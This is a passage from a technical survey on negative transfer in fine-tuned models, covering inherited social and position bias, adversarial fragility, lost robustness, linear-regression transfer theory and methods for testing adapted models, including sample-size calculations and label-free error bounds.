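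The strength of the preference did change. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences, so they don't measure how often a model would act on a stereotype when doing a task.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which person the model took the pronoun to mean. A model's bias for an occupation is how often it picks that occupation when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. They measured this bias for 40 occupations, first from the model's next-word predictions and then from its answers to a prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in all four models. In a test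 of other kinds of bias, correlations were strong for age (at least 0.98) and weaker for nationality (at least 0.42).

Prompting changes no weights, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning. In a smaller comparison in the same study, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after instruction tuning, which does change the weights. The biases before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon. The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. Instruction tuning therefore weakened the stereotypes a little and left their pattern almost unchanged.

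Earlier work on fine-tuning had mostly found weak correlations or none. Sivakumar and colleagues cite one exception, a 2021 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that biases carried over and that removing them from the source model could make the adapted model fairer.

### Social bias in CLIP

The clearest recent negative result concerns CLIP, a model of images and text. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) selected ten versions of CLIP with similar general accuracy from a set of 29. They attached each to the same language model, Phi-3, so that the combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. They kept CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only a small network connecting them.

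More biased versions of CLIP did not reliably produce more biased systems. The measures of bias included gaps in accuracy between women and men and between people with lighter and darker skin. Of 28 rank correlations between the bias of a CLIP version and that of the resulting system, none was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). A version of CLIP that did better on one group also didn't reliably lead to a system that did better on the same group.

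Ramos and colleagues attribute this to convergence. All ten connecting networks learn to translate image features into a form that the same language model can use, so the translated features become more alike. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 afterward. If so, the remaining differences in bias between the systems would be mostly noise.

With only ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All ten models are also versions of CLIP with biases, and if they all had the same bias and passed it on in full, the study would still find no correlation. The results are a good reason not to expect a fairer system from choosing the version of CLIP with the lowest bias score, but they don't show that the system's bias came from somewhere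 else. Showing that would require a comparison with an unbiased pre-trained model, as in the experiments with the yellow square.

### Why the studies of social bias disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Many earlier studies measured the source model and the adapted model differently. Sivakumar and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2022), who scored source models by the probabilities of stereotyped sentences and adapted models by running a stereotype detector on the text they generated. If the two measures capture different things, their correlation will be low even when the bias carries over completely. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure for both models, but this also makes a high correlation easier to get.

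Even a single measure of bias can be unstable. In Ramos and colleagues' study, the version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole image collection had the highest gender bias on that collection's pictures of guitars. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed. Overall bias scores on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

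The studies also correlate different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compare occupations within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compare whole models. Suppose one source model leans 40 points towards men for "carpenter" and 40 points towards women for "nurse", and another leans 20 points each way. If adaptation leaves both at 30 points each way, each model has kept its pattern of stereotypes, so comparing occupations would show complete transfer. But the difference between the models has disappeared, so comparing models would show no transfer.

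A high correlation can also hide a large improvement. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 points in the next-word test to 9.9 points with a simple prompt, yet the correlation was 0.94 and the ranking of the occupations barely changed.

Model type is another possible cause. Most of the earlier studies used masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words and have at most a few hundred million weights. Sivakumar and colleagues used far larger causal models, which predict the next word. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues fine-tuned both types and found little transfer in either.

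The adaptation method probably matters more. Prompting changes no weights. Instruction tuning does, but few of its examples are likely to bear on whether a carpenter can be a woman. Fine-tuning for a specific task can supply many relevant examples, which can correct the stereotype or reinforce it. This explanation fits Ramos and colleagues' summary of the earlier work. Steed and colleagues found that bias in the fine-tuning data affected the adapted model much more than pre-training bias did, and Wang and Russakovsky found that pre-training bias mattered only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. The explanation also fits the linear argument, in which a source weight survives if the target examples don't test it. But it remains a guess, because none of these studies of social bias compared fine-tuning for a specific task with prompting or instruction tuning while holding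 the model and the metric fixed.

### Position bias

Image models can learn to rely on where an object appears, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* measured what share of a model's output depends on position rather than image content. The share was about 0.2 for a small transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, higher than for a model trained on satellite images, where position carries no useful information.

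The source model therefore had a position bias to pass on, but fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch. One reason may be that nearly every target image tests this bias, so training reinforces the use of position if it helps with the target task and corrects it if it misleads. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and a single training run per dataset.

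Relying on position isn't always a defect. One of the target datasets contains images of house numbers, and the task is to read only the middle digit, which a model can't do without knowing where each digit is.

### Fragility inherited from the source

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) showed early on that fine-tuned models can inherit a weakness to adversarial examples (*ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*). On seven target datasets, they compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. For four of these datasets, each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on normal images and then on attacked images.

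| Target dataset | From scratch | Fixed-feature transfer | Full-network fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 | 86.5 / 3.4 | 89.8 / 15.7 |
| Food | 74.5 / 28.2 | 58.6 / 0.7 | 78.9 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 57.3 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.3 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100.0 / 99.9 | 59.6 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 2.9 |

On the pet photographs, full fine-tuning raised normal accuracy by 29 points and lowered accuracy under attack by about 25 points. On CIFAR-10, pre-training added almost nothing to normal accuracy and removed nearly all the resistance to attack. In both cases, a developer who checked only normal accuracy would have seen no reason to avoid the pre-trained model.

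A fine-tuned model's low accuracy under attack could come from the pre-trained model or from fine-tuning itself. To test which, Zhang, Sang and colleagues used the ImageNet model to make a fixed pattern that misleads it on most images. Adding the pattern to target images sharply reduced accuracy in the fine-tuned models but barely changed it in those trained from scratch. Such patterns depend on the model that produced them, so the fine-tuned models must have kept some of the source model's fragile features. On the alphabet data, they also made a pattern from a finished fine-tuned model and found that it already worked on versions from the first few batches of fine-tuning, before the model could have learned much from the letters.

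The fragility was generally worse when the target images were less like ImageNet. This may be why the letters task, which was easy and had plenty of data, gave the most extreme result.

Training from scratch is not much of a defence against stronger attacks, though, and the table uses a fairly mild one. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy on the pet photographs was 5.6% for the model trained from scratch and 1.0% for the fine-tuned model. On flowers, the fine-tuned model did better, at 11.4% against 3.5%. Training from scratch kept a large advantage only on the letters (99.7% against 0%).

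### Robustness lost during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can also be fragile because adaptation destroyed a strength that the source model had. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB to measure this. It has eight collections of images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs, including sketches, cartoons, blurred images and objects seen from odd angles. They fine-tune a model on one collection, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each collection in turn. The score for fine-tuning on collection i is the average change in accuracy:

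RIᵢ = (1/7) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − A⁰ⱼ), summed over the seven other collections j

A⁰ⱼ is the model's accuracy on collection j before fine-tuning on collection i, and Aᵢⱼ is its accuracy afterwards. The benchmark result is the mean of the eight scores. The table gives results for versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 pre-trained on different data. The last three versions had further training on ImageNet-1K before the test.

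| Pre-training data | Images | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.3 million | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The two models with the most pre-training data were the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust after it, so they can't have inherited this fragility from pre-training.

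The damage grew with the amount of pre-training data. A smaller CLIP model lost an average of 7.3 points with 100 million pre-training images, 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on fewer ImageNet photographs per class also did more harm. Even ordinary target images could cause damage. After the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 was exposed to the everyday photographs in the ImageNet validation set, its accuracy on sketches dropped from 55.4% to 23.4%.

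Hwang and colleagues don't know the cause. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the loss, since the models that lost most were slower to fit the fine-tuning data. One layer in the middle of the network changed unusually much, but freezing it made the average loss worse (50.1 points). The collapse appeared only in CLIP-type models, not in the models trained on labelled images alone, so dataset size alone can't explain it.

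The training settings also matter a great deal. After switching to the AdamW optimiser and a much lower learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points, which left it at about 57%, well above the ImageNet-1K model's starting accuracy of 42.7%. Hwang and colleagues note that the two largest datasets still came last in this setting, but that presumably refers to points lost, not final accuracy. A developer who uses similar settings may therefore still do best with the largest source model.

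Testing the source model on altered inputs before adaptation helps distinguish inherited fragility from fragility introduced by adaptation. If the source model already fails on these inputs, the adapted model may have inherited the weakness, which researchers can check by testing the adapted model with attacks built on the source model. If the source model handles the inputs well but the adapted model doesn't, the robustness was lost during adaptation.

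The distinction matters because the remedy for one problem can worsen the other. In Zhang, Sang and colleagues' experiments, freezing the source features gave the worst resistance to attack because it kept every fragile feature. In ImageNet-RIB, freezing them limited the LAION-2B model's loss to 2.0 points because it also kept the robust features. The two studies measure different things, since a model can recognise sketches well and still fail against an attacker. Elastic weight consolidation, which is similar to L2-SP but holds the most important source weights more firmly in place, cut the same model's loss from 38.1 points to 12.5. Like L2-SP, however, it can also protect weaknesses that a developer wants to remove.

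## When is fine-tuning worse than training from scratch, and how can one tell?

Whether an adapted model is more accurate on average than one trained from scratch is a separate question from which defects it inherits. For linear models with an L2-SP penalty, the accuracy question has an exact answer, which helps interpret experiments on real networks. But the answer depends on quantities a developer can't observe, so in practice the only way to find out is to test.

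### The boundary for a linear model

Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, considers two linear regression tasks, a source task with true weights w₀ and a target task with true weights w₁. Each has p weights and fewer than p training examples. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the size of the weights) on the source task gives the source model, an estimate of w₀. Training from scratch on the target task also uses ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero. Transfer uses L2-SP, which pulls them towards the source model's weights with the same strength.

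Noise in the target data adds the same amount to both risks, so the comparison depends only on where the penalty pulls. Suppose that the input coordinates are independent and vary equally (the "isotropic" case). Transfer then has the lower expected risk exactly when the source model's weights are closer to w₁ than zero is, measured by average squared distance. For Gaussian inputs and vanishingly small penalties, this condition becomes

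2⟨w₀, w₁⟩ > ‖w₀‖² + σ₀² p / (p − n₀ − 1)

where ⟨w₀, w₁⟩ is the inner product of the two sets of weights, σ₀² is the noise variance in the source labels and n₀ is the number of source examples. Hedges measures how well the tasks match by their alignment, ρ = ⟨w₀, w₁⟩ / ‖w₀‖². If the source labels have no noise, transfer helps whenever ρ is above ½.

Noise raises this threshold, sometimes by a lot. With p = 500, σ₀² = 1 and ‖w₀‖² = 10, the alignment must exceed 0.56 with 100 source examples, 0.60 with 250 and 1.01 with 450. More source data raises the threshold here because a model with almost as many examples as weights can fit noisy labels exactly only with very large weights. A ridge penalty on the source model reduces this problem.

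The condition does not depend on the number of target examples or the noise in them, so if transfer helps with 10 target examples, it also helps with 10,000, although the benefit shrinks. With vanishingly small penalties, the gap between the two risks is proportional to (p − n₁)/p, where n₁ is the number of target examples. If p = 500, going from 10 target examples to 400 cuts the gap by about four fifths.

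This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' experiment with product photographs, in which a source that helped when labels were scarce did harm when they were plentiful. The discrepancy probably arises because real inputs are not isotropic. Suppose the true target weights are (3, 1), the source model's weights are (3, −1), and the first input coordinate varies much more than the second. With very few target examples, the source model is a far better starting point than zero because its first weight is right. Once there are enough examples to learn the first weight from scratch, only the second matters, and the source model's second weight is off by 2, while zero is off by 1. Hedges also gives a general condition that allows for unequal variation, and that condition does depend on the target inputs.

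### Why the best source model is not the best one to transfer

A source model does best on its own task when its weights are close to w₀. For transfer, its weights should be close to w₁, and the multiple of w₀ closest to w₁ is ρw₀. So if ρ is below 1, the weights that are ideal for the source task are too large for the target task.

A simplified version of Hedges's argument shows by how much. Suppose that the source estimate is w₀ plus noise with total variance N, and that regularisation multiplies this estimate by a factor s. The squared error on the source task is

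(1 − s)² ‖w₀‖² + s² N

which is lowest at s = ‖w₀‖² / (‖w₀‖² + N). The squared distance to the target weights is ‖s w₀ − w₁‖² + s² N, which is lowest at ρ times that value. With ‖w₀‖² = 4, N = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best factor is 0.8 for the source task and 0.4 for transfer.

Hedges proves the corresponding result for the ridge penalty in the isotropic case, when the numbers of weights and examples are both large. The best source penalty for transfer is stronger than the best one for the source task when ρ is between 0 and 1, weaker when ρ is above 1, and equal to it only when ρ is 1. In simulations with 500 weights, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source task at ρ = 0.8 and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2.

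Small neural networks also did better with stronger regularisation. Hedges trained source models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them all in the same way.

| Source task → target task | Best weight decay for source accuracy | Best weight decay for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Round digits → angular digits (MNIST) | about 0.00001 | about 0.01 |
| Animals → mostly vehicles (CIFAR-10) | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
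| Technical → non-technical newsgroup posts | about 0.00001 | about 0.001 |

In the first two rows, the best value for transfer is also the largest Hedges tried, so the true optimum could be higher. These experiments don't show that the networks behave this way for the same reason as the linear model. Heavy weight decay also leaves a network with smaller weights, and Anguita and colleagues found that smaller initial weights can make features easier to change during fine-tuning.

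A source model's score on its own benchmark is an imperfect guide to how well it will transfer. But the theory doesn't rank different public models, because it varies only the penalty on a single source model.

### Several source models at once

A developer can often choose from many pre-trained models, or use several. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) extends L2-SP to m source models by adding up the squared distances to all of them. Each source model is a least-squares fit with no ridge penalty. The baseline is ridge regression with the best possible penalty. Under the paper's assumptions, no method that uses only the target data can beat this baseline.

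A source model's error on its own task peaks when it has about as many parameters as training examples, for the reason given above: it needs very large weights to fit the noise. The same problem appears in the condition for transfer. When all the source tasks have the same noise levels and the same number of examples ñ, transfer beats the baseline if

σ_η² + d σ_ξ² / (|d − ñ| − 1) < b (m + (m − 1)(1 − r))

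Here d is the number of parameters, σ_η² measures how much the source tasks' true weights differ from the target's, σ_ξ² is the noise in the source labels, and b is the strength of the target signal. The factor r is ñ/d if the source models have more parameters than examples, and 1 otherwise. The second term on the left becomes very large as ñ approaches d.

When d = 128, b = 1 and both noise variances are 0.1, the left side is 0.30 with 64 examples per source model. One source model meets the condition because the right side is 1. With 120 examples per source model, the left side rises to 1.93, so one model no longer meets the condition, but two do because the right side rises to 2.06. Boharon and Dar also found in their simulations that adding source models could remove the negative transfer that a single one caused.

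Adding source models helps only up to a point when each has more parameters (d) than training examples (ñ). Least squares then has many exact solutions, and the standard one, which has the smallest weights, multiplies the true weights by ñ/d on average. Using many models averages out their separate errors but not this shared shrinkage, so the target error stays above its minimum however many models one uses. Boharon and Dar correct for the shrinkage by rescaling, and choose the scale on validation data if ñ is unknown. In the simplest version of their setting, the error then approaches the minimum as the number of models grows.

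Boharon and Dar's correction undoes shrinkage, whereas Hedges recommends more of it. The two results are compatible because shrinkage limits the noise from a single source model, while averaging limits it when there are many. The correction can help only if there are more than 1 + d/ñ source models.

### Related equations that made a network worse

Some of the clearest experimental evidence of negative transfer comes from physics. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) trained networks to predict how a physical system changes over time. One target was the Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which waves steepen into shocks. They pre-trained a network on other equations, such as the heat and shallow-water equations, then fine-tuned it on simulated trajectories of the target system. The baseline was the same network trained on the same trajectories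 from random initial weights.

With only one trajectory, the pre-trained network and the one trained from scratch had similar relative errors (0.365 and 0.419, with overlapping confidence intervals). With two or more, the pre-trained network was always worse, and with 16 its error was 0.186, against 0.094 from scratch. Making three times as many passes over the 16 trajectories didn't change either error.

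To find out what caused the harm, Farazpay and Bora also pre-trained networks on data with no physics in them.

| Pre-training data | Error on Burgers with 16 trajectories |
|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 0.094 |
| Other physical equations | 0.186 |
| A fixed random smooth mapping | 0.088 |
| Smooth inputs with unrelated smooth outputs | 0.79 |
| White noise | 0.95 |

Pre-training on the random mapping worked about as well as no pre-training, so relevant physics did more harm than a made-up rule. The two noise sources contain no rule that a network could wrongly carry over, so they must have done harm by leaving the weights in a state from which fine-tuning could not recover, at least with this much data. Farazpay and Bora suggest a similar explanation for the related equations, but they consider it plausible rather than proven.

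They repeated the comparison with two other targets. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, pre-training on related equations reduced the error with one trajectory (0.52 against 0.63 from scratch) but slightly increased it with 16 (0.47 against 0.43). For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixed materials separate, pre-training more than tripled the error with 16 trajectories (0.185 against 0.055). All of these experiments used small networks and only four source equations, so they are weak evidence about models pre-trained on hundreds of physical systems.

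### Infant cries, and a different baseline

Some studies report "negative transfer" without comparing anything with training from scratch. Wu (2027), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, tested how well a classifier trained on one public collection of baby cries could recognise cries of pain in another. Each classifier used one of five feature sets, four from frozen audio models and one designed by hand. Three collections give six ordered pairs, so there were 30 transfers in total.

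In 18 of the 30 comparisons (the abstract gives 17), the score was significantly lower than the baseline after correction for multiple tests. The baseline was a classifier trained on the target collection itself, using the same frozen features. Because both sides of each comparison used the same pre-trained model, the result can't show whether pre-training did harm. It shows that labelled cries from one collection are usually a poor substitute for those from another.

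Wu's other results are closer to this report's definition of negative transfer, in which the learner keeps its target data and adds the source. In four tests, Wu translated the labels of several collections into a common scheme and trained classifiers on the combined data. All four did better than classifiers trained on the target collection alone. In one test, the score rose from 0.829 to 0.911. When Wu combined the collections with their original labels, one of the four classifiers did worse than the one trained on the target collection alone (0.435 against 0.508). The collections gave conflicting labels even to identical recordings, and most of those conflicts were over whether the baby was hungry.

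The comparison with hand-designed features comes closest to testing the effect of pre-training. On the noisiest collection, a standard tree-based classifier using those features scored 0.271 on the full set of cry categories. The four pre-trained models scored 0.205, 0.219, 0.273 and 0.318, so two of them did worse than the classifier, which used no pre-training.

### Harm hidden inside a gain

Even when transfer raises average accuracy, the fine-tuned model can get some predictions wrong that a model trained from scratch would get right. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) called this "hidden negative transfer" in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*. They trained networks to label the words in news articles, fine-tuned them on tweets and compared their predictions word by word with those of networks trained on the tweets alone. When the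 task was to divide tweets into phrases, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the predictions and made about 1.7% wrong, for a net gain of about 3 points.

Many of the broken predictions reflected conventions of the news articles. In news, a capital letter inside a sentence nearly always marks a name, and the fine-tuned networks labelled capitalised words such as "Award" and "Night" as names. They also tended to treat "'s" as a possessive, as in "the company's decision", when a tweet used it for "is". Meftah and colleagues found a unit that responded to names such as "George" before fine-tuning and to "Man" and "Father" during it.

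These are inherited defects in a model whose average accuracy improved, but the 1.7% figure probably overstates them. Two networks trained from scratch with different random seeds would also disagree on some words, so a fair estimate would subtract the predictions that change because of the seed alone.

### How large a test set has to be

A developer who wants to know whether transfer did harm should test the adapted model and the from-scratch baseline on the same items. Score each item +1 if only the adapted model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy gap g. If q is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, the variance of the score is q − g². The number of items needed is roughly

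n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² (q − g²) / g²

The value 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g if it exists. If the models disagree in this sense on 10% of items and the gap is 2 points, n is about 1,950. A 1-point gap would require about 7,800 items, and a 5-point gap about 300.

Testing both models on the same items requires much less labelling. If one model is 80% accurate and the other 82%, detecting the difference with separate test sets would take about 6,000 items per model.

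In the tweets, q was about 6.4% and g about 3 points, so around 550 words would be enough if the words were independent. But words from the same tweet are not independent, nor are photographs of the same patient or frames of the same video. It is then better to count tweets, patients or videos, or at least to use a test that accounts for the grouping, as Wu did.

A large test set can show whether one trained network beats another, but a conclusion about pre-training itself needs several runs of both fine-tuning and training from scratch, because any single run could have had a lucky random seed. Farazpay and Bora used five seeds and calculated confidence intervals for the differences. Both methods also need equally careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate, because a badly tuned baseline can hide negative transfer.

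Copies of test items in the source data can also hide negative transfer. Wu removed 1,247 duplicate files from the cry collections and still found 157 pairs of nearly identical clips shared by two of them. People who download a source model usually can't search its training data for copies, but they can collect new test items after the model's release.

### When a test finds no failures

Accuracy tests are a poor way to look for rare defects. If a model fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on f of about 3/n. A model that passes 1,000 trials could still fail on about one in 330 inputs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

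Small test sets are much less informative. One of Wu's collections had only 30 test clips, and one audio model classified all of them correctly. Using a slightly stricter, two-sided limit, Wu calculated that the model's true accuracy could still be as low as 88.4%.

These limits apply only to inputs like those in the test. If a trigger appears in one input in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of not containing it. If an attacker chooses a trigger that never occurs naturally, testing even a million ordinary items will not expose it.

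### Counterfactual tests

A developer who suspects a particular defect can test for it much more efficiently by creating inputs that would expose it. A counterfactual test takes an ordinary input, changes one feature that should not affect the answer, and checks whether the answer changes. The developer can therefore use every ordinary test item as a trial, however rare the feature is in practice. Salman and colleagues ran this kind of test with a yellow square, and Sivakumar and colleagues ran one by comparing male and female pronouns.

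As with the yellow square, the comparison model, here the from-scratch baseline, needs the same test. If adding a coloured sticker to 1,000 photographs changes the adapted model's answer in 120 cases and the baseline's in 40, the difference of 8 percentage points is the sign of an inherited defect. Comparing models adapted from two source models, one with the suspected fault and one without, would give stronger evidence, but a developer can rarely obtain such a pair.

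The main weakness of counterfactual tests is that the tester must think of the right feature to change. If a model doesn't fail on any of 1,000 photographs with a yellow sticker, its failure rate for that sticker on similar photographs is probably below 0.3%, but the test doesn't show how it would respond to a blue one. Testers can also use the source model to guide the search, as Zhang, Sang and colleagues did with their misleading pattern. This exposes weaknesses that are easy to find using the source model's weights, but it may miss a well-hidden backdoor.

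### Error bounds without labels

All these tests need either labelled examples or a suspected defect, and sometimes a developer has neither. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on labelled scans from its old scanner and now has unlabelled scans from a new one. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives a way to put an upper limit on the model's error on the new scans.

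Let S be the familiar inputs, for which there are labels, and T the new ones. (Rosenfeld and Garg call these source and target, but S here is the hospital's own labelled data and not the data behind the pre-trained model.) For two classifiers h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

where ε_T(h, h′) is the share of inputs from T on which they give different answers, and ε_S(h, h′) is the same for S. If h′ always gave the correct answer, disagreement with it would simply be error. The model's error on T would then equal its error on S plus Δ.

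Nobody has such a perfect classifier for T, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic", which tries to agree with the model on S and disagree with it on T as much as possible. The critic is a simple linear classifier that uses the model's own features or output scores. They assume that the correct answers differ from the model's by no more than the critic does, in terms of Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on T is then at most

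error on S + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where the first two terms come from samples of n_S familiar and n_T new inputs that the critic did not train on. Suppose that the model errs on 8% of the old scans, and that the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old scans and 15% of the new ones. With 5,000 scans of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is 8 + 12 + 4.8, or about 25%. With 500 of each, the last term grows to 15.2 points and the bound to about 35%.

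This puts an upper limit on the adapted model's average error, but it doesn't show whether transfer helped. To tell, the hospital would also need to know how well a model trained from scratch does on the new scans, and the method gives only upper limits on error.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections in which the new images differed from the familiar ones. For models not trained with domain-adversarial methods, the bound held in about 99% of cases when the critic used the model's output scores and in all cases when it used the full features. However, the bound was cautious, and the two versions missed the true error by an average of 15 and 28 points, respectively. The best of four earlier estimators missed by only 6.7 points, but the true error was higher than its estimate in 70% of cases.

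The bound can fail when the features don't capture the difference between S and T. If a new scan and an old one produce the same features, the critic must give both the same answer, so it can't disagree with the model on one and agree on the other. Domain-adversarial training deliberately encourages this, and with such models the output-score version held only 75% of the time. An ordinary source model could have the same problem by accident if its features leave out something that matters in the new scans. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so it doesn't cover a change in how doctors define the disease.

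Training the critic is a further problem, because disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity that gradient descent can't maximise directly. One has to use a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The measured disagreement is then too small, which makes the bound too low.

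Their loss compares the critic's score for the model's answer with its average score for the other answers. Suppose the model's answer scores 2 and the other two score 5 and −3. The critic already scores another answer higher, but the average of 5 and −3 is only 1, so the loss continues to drive updates as if the model's answer still had the highest score. Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer. In this example, p is about 0.05 and the loss is already close to zero.

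In almost 80% of 130 combinations of models and new data, the new loss gave at least as much disagreement as the old one. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than they should have when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg did not see this in their own check, perhaps because they left out the domain-adversarial models.

A critic can also warn that new data may be causing errors when it can disagree with the model much more on that data than on familiar data. Marchant and colleagues tested this on heart disease records with five levels of severity. They measured how well the method separated harmful changes from harmless samples, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With unlabelled data from only 20 patients, the method scored 0.913 with an earlier loss function and 0.984 with theirs.

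## What does theory guarantee when the source model may be bad?

Hedges's condition for helpful transfer depends on the true weights of both tasks, which a developer never knows. Research on hypothesis transfer learning, where "hypothesis" means a predictor, seeks guarantees that require only a trained source model and some labelled target examples, not the source data. Most of this theory covers learners that keep the source predictor fixed and fit a correction to it, with a penalty that keeps the correction small.

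### Estimating a single number

Suppose that the target task is to estimate an unknown mean from n samples with variance v. The source model supplies a guess s, which is off by d. The learner picks the number u that minimises

Σ (xᵢ − u)² + k (u − s)²

where k is the weight on the source. The solution is (n x̄ + k s) / (n + k), where x̄ is the sample average, so the guess counts as much as k extra samples. The expected squared error is

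(nv + k²d²) / (n + k)²

The term with v comes from noise in the samples and the term with d from the error in the guess. The sample average alone has an error of v/n, so using the source helps exactly when

d² < v (2/k + 1/n)

With n = 10 and v = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Weight on the source | Good guess (d = 0.3) | Bad guess (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no source) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| k = 1 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
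| k = 10 | 0.0475 | 0.275 |
| k = 100 | 0.075 | 0.827 |

At k = 10, the good guess halves the error and the bad one nearly triples it. The best k is v/d², which is about 11 for the good guess and 1 for the bad one. At the best k, the error is below v/n however bad the guess is, so negative transfer in this example comes entirely from setting k too high.

The best weight depends on d, which the learner doesn't know. It can estimate d from the difference between x̄ and s, but with ten samples this estimate has a standard error of 0.32, about as large as the good guess's error. If the samples are normally distributed and the learner puts the estimate into the formula v/d², the expected error is about 0.076 for the good guess and 0.124 for the bad one. The learner loses about half the benefit of the good guess and still does worse with the bad guess than with no source.

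A source model trained on limited data also gives a noisy estimate, whose variance adds to d². The risk of Hedges's L2-SP estimator likewise splits into a bias term, a term from noise in the source labels and a term from noise in the target labels. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to losses that limit the influence of outliers. There too, the advantage of transfer can shrink or disappear if the two tasks differ a lot or the source estimate is poor.

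### From a number to a predictor

Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, studied the same idea for linear predictors. The learner chooses the weights u that minimise

(1/n) Σ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ ‖u − w⁰‖²

where w⁰ holds the source weights. This is called biased regularisation, and L2-SP is the same penalty applied to the weights of a neural network. In the problem of estimating a mean, k corresponds to nλ. The penalty also has a Bayesian reading: before seeing any target data, the learner believes that the target weights are normally distributed around the source weights.

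If we write u as w⁰ + c, the problem becomes ordinary ridge regression on the residuals, yᵢ − w⁰·xᵢ. The learner fits c to the source's errors and then adds the source's prediction back. This version needs only the source model's outputs, so the source can be a deep network or any other black box.

When the source is linear, this method, like ordinary fine-tuning of a linear model, can't repair a defect in a direction in which the target inputs never vary. This holds for every λ, because the correction c is a weighted sum of those inputs.

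Kuzborskij and Orabona define negative transfer much as Wang and colleagues later did, using as the baseline a source that always outputs zero. However, their main theorem doesn't bound the negative transfer gap.

### How well leave-one-out error predicts risk

The theorem concerns leave-one-out error. To compute it, one trains on all the target examples except one, tests on that one, repeats this for every example and averages the results. For least squares, a formula gives the answer from a single fit. Let L be the leave-one-out error, R the true target risk of the trained model and R(f⁰) the target risk of the source predictor. Then

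E[(R − L)²] = O( C² [min(C², R(f⁰)/λ) + R(f⁰)] / (nλ) )

The O notation hides a constant factor. The theorem assumes squared loss, bounded inputs and labels, and λ of at least 1/n. It also assumes the learner clips its correction to the range from −C to C, where C is at least the largest possible label plus the largest source output. The proof uses stability, meaning that leaving out one example changes the trained model's loss only a little.

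If the source does well on the target task, the right side is small, so leave-one-out error is a reliable guide to risk even with few examples. A developer can then use it to choose λ or the weight on each source. This result gave the first theoretical explanation of why earlier methods that tuned the source's weight this way had worked on small datasets.

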